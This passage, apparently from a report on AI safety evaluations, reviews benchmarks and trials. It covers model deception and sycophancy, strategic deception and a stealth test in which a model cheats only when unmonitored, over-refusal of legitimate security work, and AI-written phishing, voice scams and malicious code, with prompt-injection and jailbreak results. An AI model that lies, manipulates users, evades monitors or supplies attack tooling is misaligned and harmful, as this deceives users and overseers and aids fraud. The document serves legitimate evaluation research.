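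Google DeepMind used the method for this kind of comparison when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro. The new model used manipulative cues at a higher rate even when its only instruction was to help a simulated user reach a decision. This is the more worrying half of the result, because nobody had asked the model to influence the user.

### Whether a model will try to persuade

Some tests measure only whether a model tries to persuade, because even an eloquent model won't win anyone over to terrorism if it refuses to argue for it. In the Attempt to Persuade Eval, a benchmark from 2025, one model is told to argue for a position that may be harmful, a second plays the listener, and a third judges whether each message tries to persuade. Whether the listener changes its mind doesn't affect the score. PersuSafety, a benchmark that Akbulut and colleagues describe, tests whether models reject unethical persuasion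 tasks and how strongly outside pressure affects this.

Measuring attempts separately from success prevents the common mistake of confusing a model's willingness to persuade with its ability. Suppose one model agrees to argue for a conspiracy theory in half of its conversations and convinces 40% of listeners when it does, while another always agrees but convinces only 20%. Both convince 20% of listeners overall, but the first is more dangerous because anyone who gets around its refusals doubles its success rate.

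These tests also suit simulation well, because they measure the model's behaviour, not the listener's reaction. Most of the earlier objections to simulated people are therefore weaker here, although a model may still be more or less willing with a real person than with a simulated one.

Before Gemini 3 Pro was released, outside testers sent it about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation, extremism and harm to democracy, concentrating on how malicious people might use the model. They counted overtly harmful responses with their own classification model, which subject experts had validated. According to Google DeepMind, such responses were rare. This is reassuring about crude propaganda, but a classifier might not flag a calm, well-written essay that leads its reader towards an extremist group as overtly harmful.

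A model's willingness to cooperate can also depend heavily on who gives the instructions. xAI ran an automated audit in which another model built scenarios to pressure Grok into various kinds of misuse, not only persuasion. Grok 4.20 cooperated in 14% of the chat scenarios, slightly less than Grok 4. When a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model) encouraged misuse, it cooperated in 32%, twice Grok 4's rate. xAI attributes the increase to the new model following system prompts better. The 32% figure is more relevant to mass persuasion, because someone running a propaganda operation would probably write their own system prompt.

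### Telling a lie from a mistake

Deception is harder to test than persuasion because a false statement isn't necessarily a lie. The evaluator also has to find out what the model believes. MASK, a benchmark that Ren and colleagues published in 2025, puts the model in a situation where it has a reason to lie and records its answer. The evaluator then asks about the same fact in a separate conversation without that pressure and compares the two answers.

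In an invented example, a system prompt makes the model a sales assistant for a company that renovates old houses and tells it to keep customers from worrying. A customer asks whether dust from old lead paint could harm a toddler, and the model replies that it's harmless. The evaluator then opens several new conversations without the sales scenario and asks in different words whether lead dust is dangerous to small children.

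| Answer to the customer | Answers without pressure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Always dangerous | A lie |
| Harmless | Always harmless | A mistake |
| Harmless | Sometimes dangerous, sometimes harmless | No settled belief, so not a lie |
| Changes the subject | Always dangerous | Not a lie, though the customer may be misled |

"Belief" here means an answer that stays the same when the evaluator varies the question. This definition seems good enough for these tests. If a model gives one answer whenever nothing is at stake and the opposite answer when a lie would help its employer, the customer is in much the same position as one dealing with a dishonest salesman.

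xAI used a modified version of MASK and found that Grok 4.20 lied on 27% of questions, down from 43% for Grok 4. It suggests that the improvement may come from better instruction-following, the same trait it blames for the model's greater willingness to obey harmful system prompts. If so, the lower rate may not mean that the model cares more about the truth, and a different set of instructions could bring the lies back.

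xAI's calculation of the rate also favours models with fewer settled beliefs, because it divides the number of lies by all the questions, including those on which the model has no settled belief. Suppose one model has settled beliefs on 80 of 100 questions and lies about 24 of them, while another has settled beliefs on only 40 and lies about 20. The first model's rate is 24% and the second's is 20%, although the second lied on half the questions where it had a settled belief and the first on only 30%. Developers should publish the number of settled beliefs next to the rate.

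A related fault is sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they seem to want to hear. In one test, a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer. Grok 4.20 changed its answer in 4% of cases, compared with 7% for Grok 4. In another test, xAI made two versions of real conversations, giving the user opposite beliefs in each, for example about whether aliens exist. The model's replies differed substantially in 35% of the pairs, hardly better than before. A model can apparently learn to keep its answers to chemistry questions when a user suggests a wrong one, yet still adapt to the user on subjects where the right answer is less obvious.

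### Deception in ordinary use

MASK deliberately puts models under pressure, so its rates don't show how often ordinary users are deceived. OpenAI tried to estimate this for GPT-5.4 Thinking before releasing it. It took conversations representative of recent GPT-5.2 Thinking use, removed identifying details, and had the new model write a new final reply to each. An automated system then labelled these replies for several kinds of deceptive behaviour, including asking for unnecessary confirmations and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations, both of which OpenAI had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking.

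These are minor deceptions compared with fraud. OpenAI uses the estimates mainly to check that a new model isn't much worse than the last one, and it concluded that the release was unlikely to cause a very significant increase in misaligned behaviour. The method's great advantage is that the questions come from real people with real purposes. But it replaces only the final reply, while a deception that develops over a long task may depend on many earlier steps. OpenAI acknowledges that reproducing the full context of real use is hard and that the mix of conversations changes over time.

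Automated tests can also miss rare behaviour. In the same exercise, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, which leaves about 466 violations per million. An evaluator would need more than 100,000 conversations to expect to see 50 of them. If a model told a serious, calculated lie once in ten million conversations, a test of this kind would almost certainly miss it, but a widely used model might tell such a lie every day.

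### Strategic deception

Strategic deception means misleading someone to gain an advantage. Outside testers looked for it in a slightly earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro by putting the model in situations where it could benefit from deceiving a user or developer about what it had done. They found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances".

Google DeepMind reviewed the tests and accepted that similar behaviour could occasionally affect users when the model carries out real tasks. But it considered severe harm very unlikely, because the model wasn't good enough at hiding its actions or at understanding its own situation. It based this judgement on a separate set of challenges. In one, the model works in customer support and can resolve more tickets by breaking the rules, while another system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. To get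 the best score, the model has to work out how the checks operate and cheat only when it won't be caught. Gemini 3 Pro solved one of the four stealth challenges and three of the eleven on situational awareness.

This is a sensible reason for releasing the model, but the developer should still correct its tendency to deceive. A model that deceives clumsily is mostly a nuisance, but the next one may be better at hiding it, and the problem will be much bigger if the developer hasn't corrected the tendency by then. Google DeepMind also didn't publish how often the model deceived people or what the "limited circumstances" were, so outsiders can't tell whether "substantial" means 10% of the time or 90%.

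### What fooling a model can show

In MakeMePay, GPT-4o played the con artist's target and gave away imaginary money. A person with $100 has bills to pay, may have been cheated before, and can close the chat or phone a friend. So a payment rate of 57% doesn't establish that the same con artist would get money from even 5% of people.

Tests in which another language model plays the victim can also underestimate a model's ability to manipulate people, so a low score doesn't prove that the model is safe. Language models have learned from many descriptions of scams, and a simulated victim may recognise a trick that would work on someone who is tired or lonely.

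The choice of simulated victim also makes scores hard to compare over time. If a developer replaces the victim with a smarter one at each release, scores may fall even though the manipulators are improving. If it keeps the old one, new models may win by exploiting quirks that no human shares. Running both versions for a while would make the scores consistent with each other, but it wouldn't show how they relate to effects on people.

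Akbulut and colleagues conclude that benchmarks are insufficient for measuring successful manipulation, because it happens only when a person changes their mind. This is true by definition, but simulated tests could still serve as a warning if they predicted the human results. Researchers could check this by testing perhaps ten models on both simulated people and volunteers and comparing the rankings. GPT-4.5 has results of both kinds, having won most of its word games and shifted the political opinions of British volunteers, but researchers can't tell from one model whether the two abilities rise together. Until someone makes this comparison, it makes sense to use simulated persuasion tests to choose which models and tactics to study with people, but not to clear a model for release.

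Fooling a model is itself the harm in one case, when the model acts as a person's agent. People now let AI agents read their email, browse the web and spend money, and an attacker who deceives the agent doesn't have to deceive its owner. When xAI tested Grok 4.20 as an agent, prompt injection attacks, which hide instructions in material the agent reads, succeeded 33% of the time.

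## Measuring phishing and fraud

Phishing is easier to measure than most manipulation, because the attacker wants something an evaluator can observe, such as a click, a password or a payment. It's also easier to test on people ethically, since many employers already send their staff fake phishing emails as training.

### The stages of an attack

A phishing attack can have up to five stages, and a model could help with any of them.

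| Stage | What an evaluator can measure | How well existing tests cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Accuracy of the profile, time taken | A few trials |
| Writing the message | Readers' ratings, cost per message | Well, though sometimes by ratings alone |
| Getting a click | Share of recipients who open the link | Several trials with people |
| Keeping up a conversation | Trust, and compliance with a later request | Small trials and simulated victims |
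| Obtaining access or money | Passwords entered, accounts taken over, money lost | Hardly at all with real people |

Ratings are the weakest of these measures. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI-written emails as more realistic and less suspicious than samples of real phishing. But people who have agreed to judge emails read them more carefully than people going through their own inboxes.

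Clicks are better evidence, but a person may click, notice something odd about the login page and close it. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) describes an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks that supports measuring how many people give away their passwords and how many report the email, as well as how many click. Most trials of AI phishing still measure nothing after the click.

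### Automated emails against human experts

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early trial, reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They built a tool that used language models to look someone up online, profile them, and write and send them a tailored email. They recruited 101 people, mainly around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned each to one of four groups.

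| Type of email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, slightly adapted | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Fully automated | 54% |
| Automated, with a person checking and correcting | 56% |

With about 25 people in each group, a single click changed the rate by four percentage points. The model clearly beat ordinary spam, but the trial could easily have missed a real difference of 20 points between the model and the experts. The experts also sent the same email to everyone in their group, while the model tailored each email to its recipient, so the trial didn't compare the model with the best email an expert could write for one target.

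The trial was more informative about how well the tool researched targets and how much labour it saved. The tool's profiles were accurate and useful for 88% of targets, and it profiled the wrong person in 4% of cases. Researchers who did the same work by hand for four targets took about 34 minutes per target. The automated version cost about four cents per email. The trial appeared in a journal in June 2026 as *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), with the same click rates, so the results are still for models from 2024.

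### A trial on 7,741 university staff

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run as part of a German university's phishing training. The researchers searched the web for each employee's email address and found public information about roughly half of the 7,741 staff. Most of these people got an email personalised by a model, and 100 got one personalised by hand by a senior researcher, after five minutes of reading and two of writing. The remaining staff, and some of those with public information, got a generic email.

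| Type of email | Sent | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by a model | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 100 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by a model | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |

The researchers conclude that personalisation by a model almost tripled the click rate. This probably overstates the effect, because most of the generic emails went to people with no public information, who clicked less. About 600 people with public information also got a generic email, and their click rates averaged roughly 6%. Compared with this group, personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.7, which is still a large increase given that it cost three cents per email.

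The person did far better than the model here, whereas Heiding's team found that they did equally well. This may be because the person tailored every email this time, and because Czybik and colleagues used small models that an attacker could run privately on one graphics card, which are much weaker than frontier models. KSL, a Utah news outlet, reports in *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* that researchers at Brigham Young University found AI-written scams more successful than human-written ones. It is not known whether a current frontier model would match the 24.2%, but a developer could find out by repeating Czybik and colleagues' trial with its own model.

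The phishing emails got clicks from more than 12% of people with little or moderate public information, but from only about 6% of those with the most. When the models had a lot of material, they tended to paraphrase it and lose the details that would have made the email convincing. People with a large public profile may also be warier. A stronger model might keep the convincing details, so evaluators shouldn't assume that well-known people are safe from phishing.

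The university had warned staff about the exercise a week before it began, which probably lowered every click rate. The researchers also had their emails bypass the spam filter, which could have raised the rates, although the filter turned out to catch almost nothing.

### Older adults

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve of them, or 11%, clicked on at least one. The volunteers had agreed to take part in a study about emails and got up to three emails within a few days, so they may have been more careful than usual. Too few people clicked to rank the models that wrote the emails.

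The main gap is that nobody in this trial got a human-written email, so we can't tell how much the models added. An earlier experiment without AI gives some idea of how vulnerable older people already were. *Scam awareness found to be best defense for older adults* (Medical Xpress, 2023) describes how researchers staged a fake government scam, with letters, emails and calls from a live person, for 644 people with an average age of about 86. Of these, 16.4% went along with it without any scepticism, and nearly three-quarters of that group gave away personal information. The 16.4% isn't comparable with the rate in this trial, which used only email rather than three channels. But repeating the earlier experiment with both AI and human callers would be a good test of uplift.

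### Voice calls

Phone scams used to need a person to make each call. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) tested automated voice phishing ("vishing") by connecting a language model to speech software and having it call 240 paid participants, who played employees of a fictitious company. The system got sensitive information from 52% of them, including 77% of those given no warning and 33% of those given the strongest warning. A successful call cost between $0.50 and $1.16.

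Those percentages are probably too high for real life, because the secrets were invented and nobody stood to lose anything by revealing them. The fall from 77% to 33% is more useful, since every group was playing the same game.

For *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (2026), Heiding, Verdun and colleagues gave 4,100 US adults a recording or transcript of a scam call and asked how they would respond. Across five types of scam, 16.5% said they would or might comply, and the figure reached 36% when the caller posed as a relative in distress. These answers are people's predictions of their own behavior, and many who said they might comply would have hung up on a real call. But a live caller could also persuade some people a recording would not, by answering their objections.

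The best voice models got ratings similar to those of human callers, and occasionally slightly better. But the researchers think the main risk is economic. They estimate that a human-run operation loses money at US wages, while calls made by several of the AI models appear to be profitable.

### Scams that last for weeks

In a romance-baiting scam, a criminal befriends someone online over weeks or months and then steers them into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) tested whether a model could do the befriending. For seven days, 22 volunteers texted with two partners they believed were human, but one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers, and the human partner persuaded 18%.

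That is ten people against four. Volunteers also reported significantly more trust in the AI and sent it most of their messages. But the AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners a puzzle game, so some people may have preferred the productivity app. The human partners were also university staff with six hours of training, who presumably cared less about succeeding than a professional scammer would. The trial is therefore weak evidence that models are better than criminals at this kind of manipulation, but fairly good evidence that a model can keep up a friendship for a week and exploit it.

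Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff did only the first two stages, finding targets and winning their trust. Senior staff then extracted the money, a stage insiders considered too important to automate. The week-long trial therefore covered the kind of work that most staff do, but installing an app is a poor proxy for handing over savings.

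### Meta's simulated victims

Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024), in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, describe a cheaper test with simulated victims, which Meta used for its Llama 3 models:

1. A language model invents a victim, with a job, interests, location and cultural background.
2. A language model plays this victim in a conversation.
3. The model under test tries to build rapport and persuade the victim to do something unsafe, such as opening a malicious file or revealing company secrets.
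4. Another model judges the attempt.

Meta ran each model through 250 cases, using versions of Llama 3 without safety training. Four people also rated ten cases per model for persuasion, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), without knowing which model they were reading. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 2.90, the largest Llama 3 model 2.62 and Mixtral 8x22b 1.53. All of these models are now far out of date.

The automated judge's scores correlated strongly with those of human raters (r = 0.89), so the judge is a reasonable replacement for them. But both rated how persuasive a conversation looked, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that simulated victims may not behave like real people.

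The scores also leave out most of the other stages, since the model doesn't have to research a real person, get past a spam filter or use the access it gains. The test doesn't compare the model with a human attacker or measure cost. Meta concluded that Llama 3 was unlikely to pose a greater risk than models already available to the public, but that comparison doesn't measure how much any of them would help a criminal.

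### Cost per click

Uplift can also come entirely from lower costs. Suppose an expert's phishing message costs $20, a model's message costs 10 cents, and each gets a click half the time.

| | Expert | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per message | $20 | $0.10 |
| Share who click | 50% | 50% |
| Cost per click | $40 | $0.20 |
| Clicks for $2,000 | 50 | 10,000 |

The cost per click is the cost of a message divided by the share of people who click. It falls from $40 for the expert to 20 cents for the model, a factor of 200, although the model is no more persuasive. An evaluator who tested only persuasiveness would report no uplift. Even if the model were much less persuasive than the expert and only one in ten people clicked, each click would cost $1, compared with the expert's $40.

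The trial by Czybik and colleagues measured the same pattern. The person got more than twice as many clicks per email, but each email took about 29 minutes of skilled work, while each of the model's emails cost about 30 cents.

However, cost per click can exaggerate the uplift, because the attacker still has to turn clicks into money or access. If this takes another $60 of human work per click, the total is $100 with the expert's messages and $60.20 with the model's, so the attacker saves about 40% overall rather than 99.5%. Evaluators should therefore estimate the cost of the whole attack wherever they can.

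The least certain number in estimates of phishing profits is the probability that a click pays off. When Heiding's team estimated these profits in 2024, they found no credible figure for it and borrowed conversion rates from ordinary marketing. At the lowest rate (0.6%), someone in the US using the automated tool would make about $11 an hour less than in an average job, and at the highest (7.9%), about $310 an hour more. The team hoped to study what happens after the click in later work, which would probably improve the estimates more than measuring click rates again.

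### Whether cheap phishing could be catastrophic

Winters (2026) testified to the US Senate's committee on aging that Americans reported losing $20.87 billion to scams in 2025, and cited an estimate of up to $148.2 billion including unreported losses. These figures cover all online scams, whether or not they used AI.

If AI added $200 billion a year to fraud losses in the US alone, enough to reach the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, it would more than double even the higher estimate of those losses. This is possible, but losses are unlikely to grow in proportion to the number of messages, because criminals still have to move the money and people become more suspicious as they receive more scams. The total would also come from millions of separate crimes, while the state laws require a single incident. Cheaper phishing therefore seems to be a very serious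 crime problem, but probably not a catastrophic one by itself.

However, an attacker who uses phishing to start a larger attack may need only one click by the right person. Suppose each of the n employees who receive an email clicks independently with probability p, where p is roughly one of the click rates Czybik and colleagues measured. The chance of at least one click is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Click rate | Chance of a click among 50 employees | Chance of a click among 5 employees |
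|---|---|---|
| 4% (generic) | 87% | 18% |
| 10% (personalised by a model) | 99% | 41% |
| 24% (personalised by a person) | Almost 100% | 75% |

When any of 50 people could let an attacker in, a more persuasive model adds little because generic spam is nearly good enough already. Persuasiveness makes a big difference when only five engineers have access to the system the attacker wants. A model that matched an expert's click rate at a computer's cost would be most dangerous here, because an attacker could tailor emails to the five right people at every power company in a country. The damage after a click depends on whether the attacker, or the model, can carry out the rest of the intrusion.

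### Filters, accounts and training

Spam filters don't reliably stop personalised phishing. When Czybik and colleagues tested their emails against a university's commercial filter, it flagged 1 of 3,949. Older filters look for text and links that have appeared before, but a model can write a new email for every recipient. Filters do better once an attack is under way and its emails share a feature, such as the sender's name.

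Language models may be better at spotting phishing. In the 2024 study by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged about 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of the 18 legitimate ones. But with only 18 legitimate emails, a filter that wrongly flags 15% of legitimate mail, too many for any office, would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none. Long scams are harder to detect because a friendly chat contains nothing suspicious. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used safety filters, and none of the filters detected any.

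Account protection is more dependable because it still works after someone has been fooled. If a login requires a second factor, such as a physical security key, a stolen password isn't enough. A code sent by text message is weaker, because a person can be tricked into typing it into the fake page too. Organisations can also limit what each account can reach. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where two of the trial's researchers work, recommends planning on the assumption that personalised phishing will eventually compromise some accounts. Banks can limit the damage to individuals by declining payments. One of the people who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's trial, an 85-year-old retired physician, said he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the payment.

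None of these measures is new. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Ask a security trainer* says that AI has made phishing more effective, but that the defences remain largely the same and still help a lot.

Czybik and colleagues cite some studies that found staff training effective and others that found little benefit. The warnings in the phone experiment clearly helped, but participants had heard them shortly before the call, and a yearly training course is easier to forget. Some traditional advice is also going out of date. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) compared human and synthetic voices reading the same scam scripts, and its findings suggest the cues people use to recognise a real person no longer work well against modern speech software.

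Even good training can't eliminate clicks. If it had halved the click rate for the model's personalised emails at the university, about 165 people would still have clicked. Training probably helps more by getting people to report suspicious emails quickly, because one early report can let the security team block the sender for everyone else.

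## Testing whether a model writes harmful code

A phishing email can get an attacker into a network, but the attacker then needs software to steal data, lock files or spread to other machines. Evaluators test in several ways whether a model would supply that software, and the results of different tests are easy to confuse.

### Three separate questions

An evaluator can ask three things about a model that writes code:

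- **Compliance:** does it go along with a request for malicious code?
- **Function:** does the resulting code do what the attacker wanted?
- **Security:** does it write code with security holes when an ordinary user asks for ordinary software?

Misuse depends only on whether the model agrees to help and whether its code works, because an attacker needs both. The security of the code matters to well-meaning programmers, whose websites might otherwise be broken into. Yet *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026), a review of thirteen sets of malicious-code requests, found that many benchmarks described as tests of "code security" contain only harmless requests.

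Meta's CyberSecEval series has included both kinds of test from the start. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) built the insecure-code test in the first version, *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, by writing 189 rules that recognise 50 common weaknesses and using them to find insecure lines in open-source programs. They then gave a model either the ten lines before the mistake or a description of the task, and checked whether it made the same mistake. The models tested in 2023 did so 30% of the time. Models that were better at coding made these mistakes more often, possibly because they had learned human coding habits, including bad ones, more faithfully. Wan and colleagues repeated the autocomplete test in 2024 and found a rate of 31%. They classed insecure code as a risk to software developers and their users, separate from the risk to third parties from phishing and hacking.

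The tests by Santos de Moura and colleagues showed that insecure code is still common in 2026. Endor Labs, a security company, tests whether a coding agent can repair flaws in real software without breaking it. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, scored 59.8% for function and 19.0% for security. Anthropic had launched the model with benchmarks that mostly measured skill at attacking software, so a model can apparently be much better at attacking software than at repairing it.

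### How a request benchmark works

The misuse part of the first CyberSecEval shows how evaluators build and score a set of malicious requests:

1. Security professionals wrote fragments of sentences, including references to attack techniques, and combined them into requests.
2. A language model varied the wording. The final set had 1,000 requests, 100 for each of ten categories from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, such as surveying a target, staying hidden and stealing data.
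3. The model under test answered each request three times.
4. A simple program looked for the standard phrases of a refusal.
5. If it found none, one language model spelled out what the answer would mean for an attack, and another judged whether the answer would really help.

The score is the share of answers judged helpful to an attacker. Bhatt and colleagues checked 465 answers by hand. They found that 94% of the answers the system flagged were helpful, but it flagged only 84% of the helpful ones. The measured compliance rate averaged 52% across models, and correcting for both error rates raises it to about 58% (52 × 0.94 / 0.84).

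Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) reported in *CyberSecEval 2* that average compliance had fallen to 28% by April 2024. They took this as a sign that developers had started to train models against such requests. The two rounds covered different models, so the fall isn't a reliable measure of progress.

In *RMCBench*, Chen, Ning and colleagues (2024) studied how much the form of a request affects whether models refuse it. They collected malicious code from public repositories, sorted it into eleven types, and wrote 473 requests based on it. The refusal rates below are averages over eleven models that are now long out of date.

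| Form of the request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Uses an openly malicious word, such as the name of an attack | 61% |
| Describes what the program should do, without such words | 28% |
| Adds a jailbreak (a text meant to get round refusals) to that description | 36% |
| Asks the model to complete unfinished malicious code | 15% |
| Asks the model to translate malicious code into another programming language | 7% |

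Models seem to have reacted largely to vocabulary. Surprisingly, the jailbreaks raised the average refusal rate. Many of them were written for ChatGPT, and other models may have refused more often because the trick was so obvious.

RMCBench also shows that an automated judge can count too many answers as harmful. GPT-4 sorted the answers into refusals, harmful answers and unclear ones, and the researchers checked 269 of its decisions. Of the 38 answers that the researchers considered unclear, GPT-4 labelled 27 as harmful, including some that contained only meaningless scraps of code. Those 27 made up about 14% of all the answers it called harmful. It recognised all 60 refusals, so a refusal rate from this judge is fairly trustworthy.

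### Why the scores aren't comparable

The thirteen sets of requests in Young and Moody's review range in size from 100 to 12,662 and don't share a list of malware types. None has a published standard statistic for how well raters agreed on what counts as a refusal.

The choice of judge alone can make a large difference. For MalwareBench, a set of 3,520 requests from 2025, three experts labelled 300 answers. GPT-4o agreed with the experts about 80% of the time, but two other models tried as judges agreed less than 70%.

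Many benchmarks also mix requests for code with requests for explanations, so a model's refusal rate depends on the proportion of each. Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests to explain an attack but only 40% of requests to write the code. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, its refusal rate is 65%. If four-fifths of the requests are for explanations, the rate rises to 80%, and the same model looks much safer.

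The gap in this example is invented, but real ones can be larger. In an unpublished test that Young and Moody cite from their own work, thirteen coding models all refused requests for code less often than requests for knowledge, by between 4.5 and 71.8 percentage points. For safety, models should refuse code more often, since someone who gets only an explanation still has to write the program.

The same researchers tried to fix this in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (Young and Moody, 2026). They had five models from different developers sort 3,133 requests from four older sets into requests for code and requests for knowledge. The models agreed closely (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the resulting bank has 1,554 requests for code. Human experts might draw the line in a different place, but I wouldn't expect a big difference, because "write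 this program" and "explain this program" are easy to tell apart.

### Results for 2026 models

The best current figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave its models the tools of Claude Code, its coding agent, and tested them on 122 requests. Half were malicious, such as creating malware, writing code to flood a website with traffic or building software to monitor someone without their consent. The other half were sensitive but permitted, such as testing a website for weaknesses. Anthropic ran each request ten times on each model, without the extra safeguards it may add for public use.

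| Model | Malicious requests refused | Permitted requests helped with |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% |

These refusal rates are far higher than those in RMCBench, but the requests are different, so the gap doesn't measure how much models have improved.

A refusal rate of 90.3% also means that Mythos 5.1 didn't refuse about 59 of the 610 malicious attempts. It may accept about six of the 61 requests every time and always refuse the rest. Or it may accept each request about one time in ten, in which case an attacker who tried ten times would have a 64% chance of success (1 − 0.903¹⁰). Developers should publish the results for each request as well as the average, because attackers can try again.

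### Checking whether the code works

Finding out whether malicious code works requires running it, which is risky. CyberSecEval 2 (Bhatt et al.) used a judge model to read the code instead. This made the test safer, cheaper and easier for others to repeat, but a judge model can mistake code that looks convincing for code that works.

In *RedCode*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran coding agents' code inside a container, a sealed-off environment on a computer, with files, websites and running programs for the code to act on. In 4,050 tests, they told an agent to do something risky, such as deleting an important system file. A script then checked whether the file was gone. They scored each test as a refusal, a failed attempt or a success, so an agent that tried and failed wasn't counted as having refused. But many of these tests involve ordinary programming mistakes, so the overall score only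 partly measures misuse.

Another 160 tests asked for malware. Guo and colleagues presented each request as an unfinished function with a detailed description, which the models rarely refused to complete. They used GPT-4 and a compiler to judge whether the code was complete and ran, and submitted it to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. The models tested ran as agents and, again, are no longer current.

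| Model | Refused | Judged correct | Flagged by antivirus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.1% | 72.5% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4 | 11.3% | 66.9% | 5.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 75.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus | 96.9% | 3.1% | 0% |

Guo and colleagues concluded that the models' malware was still far less malicious than malware written by people. Antivirus results are weak evidence for this, though it may well have been true in 2024. Scanners are best at recognising programs that resemble known malware, so they could miss a new program that works and flag a broken copy of an old one. Running each program against a dummy target and checking the damage would be more informative.

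Young and Moody describe JAWS-Bench, a 2025 benchmark that more directly compares how often models comply with malicious requests and how often the resulting code works. Seven models, working as coding agents, accepted 61% of malicious text requests on average, but only 27% of the requests led to code that ran from start to finish. A compliant answer can fail because it calls a library that doesn't exist, leaves the difficult part as a comment, or assumes a system the victim doesn't use. A skilled attacker could repair some of these programs, but a beginner might not understand the errors well enough to fix them.

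This gap has probably narrowed a lot for the strongest models, so it's no longer safe to assume that a frontier model's malicious code won't work. In one of Anthropic's 2026 tests, a model gets a set of known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and has to turn one into a working exploit. To get full marks, the exploit must read a secret and copy it somewhere else, which ordinary code on a web page couldn't do. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts with its safeguards off, and Opus 5 in 131. The test leaves out some of the browser's defences, and a full attack involves many more steps, which evaluators test separately.

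### From compliance to harm

Suppose evaluators send a model 100 malicious requests. It complies with 30, and 6 of the resulting programs work when run. Its compliance rate is 30% and its rate of working harmful output is 6%. A second model complies with only 10 of the 100 requests, but 8 of its programs work, so it has a lower compliance rate but a higher rate of working harmful output.

| | First model | Second model |
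|---|---|---|
| Complies | 30% | 10% |
| Produces working harmful code | 6% | 8% |
| Share of compliant answers that work | 20% | 80% |

By compliance alone, the second model looks three times as safe. Someone who wants working malware would do better with it.

Suppose the first model's 6 programs are all simple scripts that anyone could find online in a few minutes. The rate is still 6%, but the uplift is close to zero, since the model has only saved the attacker a short search. If one of the 6 is instead a working exploit for a flaw with no published exploit, the rate is the same, but that program could matter more than the other five combined. Evaluators therefore need to judge the uplift from each working program as well as count the programs.

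Most request benchmarks are poor tests of catastrophic risk, though they test refusals well and developers can use them to check whether safety training has worked. Chen and colleagues based RMCBench on GitHub repositories with at least 200 stars (a rough measure of popularity), which means much of the code they asked for was already public. In the completion and translation tasks, they gave the model most or all of the malicious code. A model that complied with every request would have shown poor judgement but given a competent attacker little help.

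### Dual use and wrongly refused requests

Whether code is harmful often depends on the user's intent and whether they have permission to run it, and a model usually has only the user's word for either. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a script that encrypts someone's home directory, which the owner might run for privacy or a criminal might use to demand a ransom. Similarly, security testers and attackers both use exploits.

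Developers therefore have to measure how often a model refuses legitimate work. In CyberSecEval 2, Bhatt and colleagues introduced the False Refusal Rate, the share of harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses as dangerous. They wrote harmless requests that sound suspicious, many of them about defending systems. Several models refused fewer than 15% of these, but CodeLlama-70B refused 70%. That model had looked like a big improvement on related models in the test of malicious requests. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on that test, even though security teams couldn't use it.

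Anthropic's 61 permitted requests serve the same purpose in 2026. Opus 5 helped with the most permitted requests but refused the fewest malicious ones, which shows some tension between the two aims. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but wrongly refused more legitimate ones. The trade-off isn't fixed, since Mythos 5 refused as many malicious requests as Sonnet 5 and helped with more of the permitted ones.

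Even a low error rate affects many people if most users are honest. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 security requests are malicious. At Mythos 5.1's rates, the model would refuse about 90 of those and fail to help with about 158 of the 9,900 legitimate ones, so nearly two-thirds of the requests it turned away would be legitimate.

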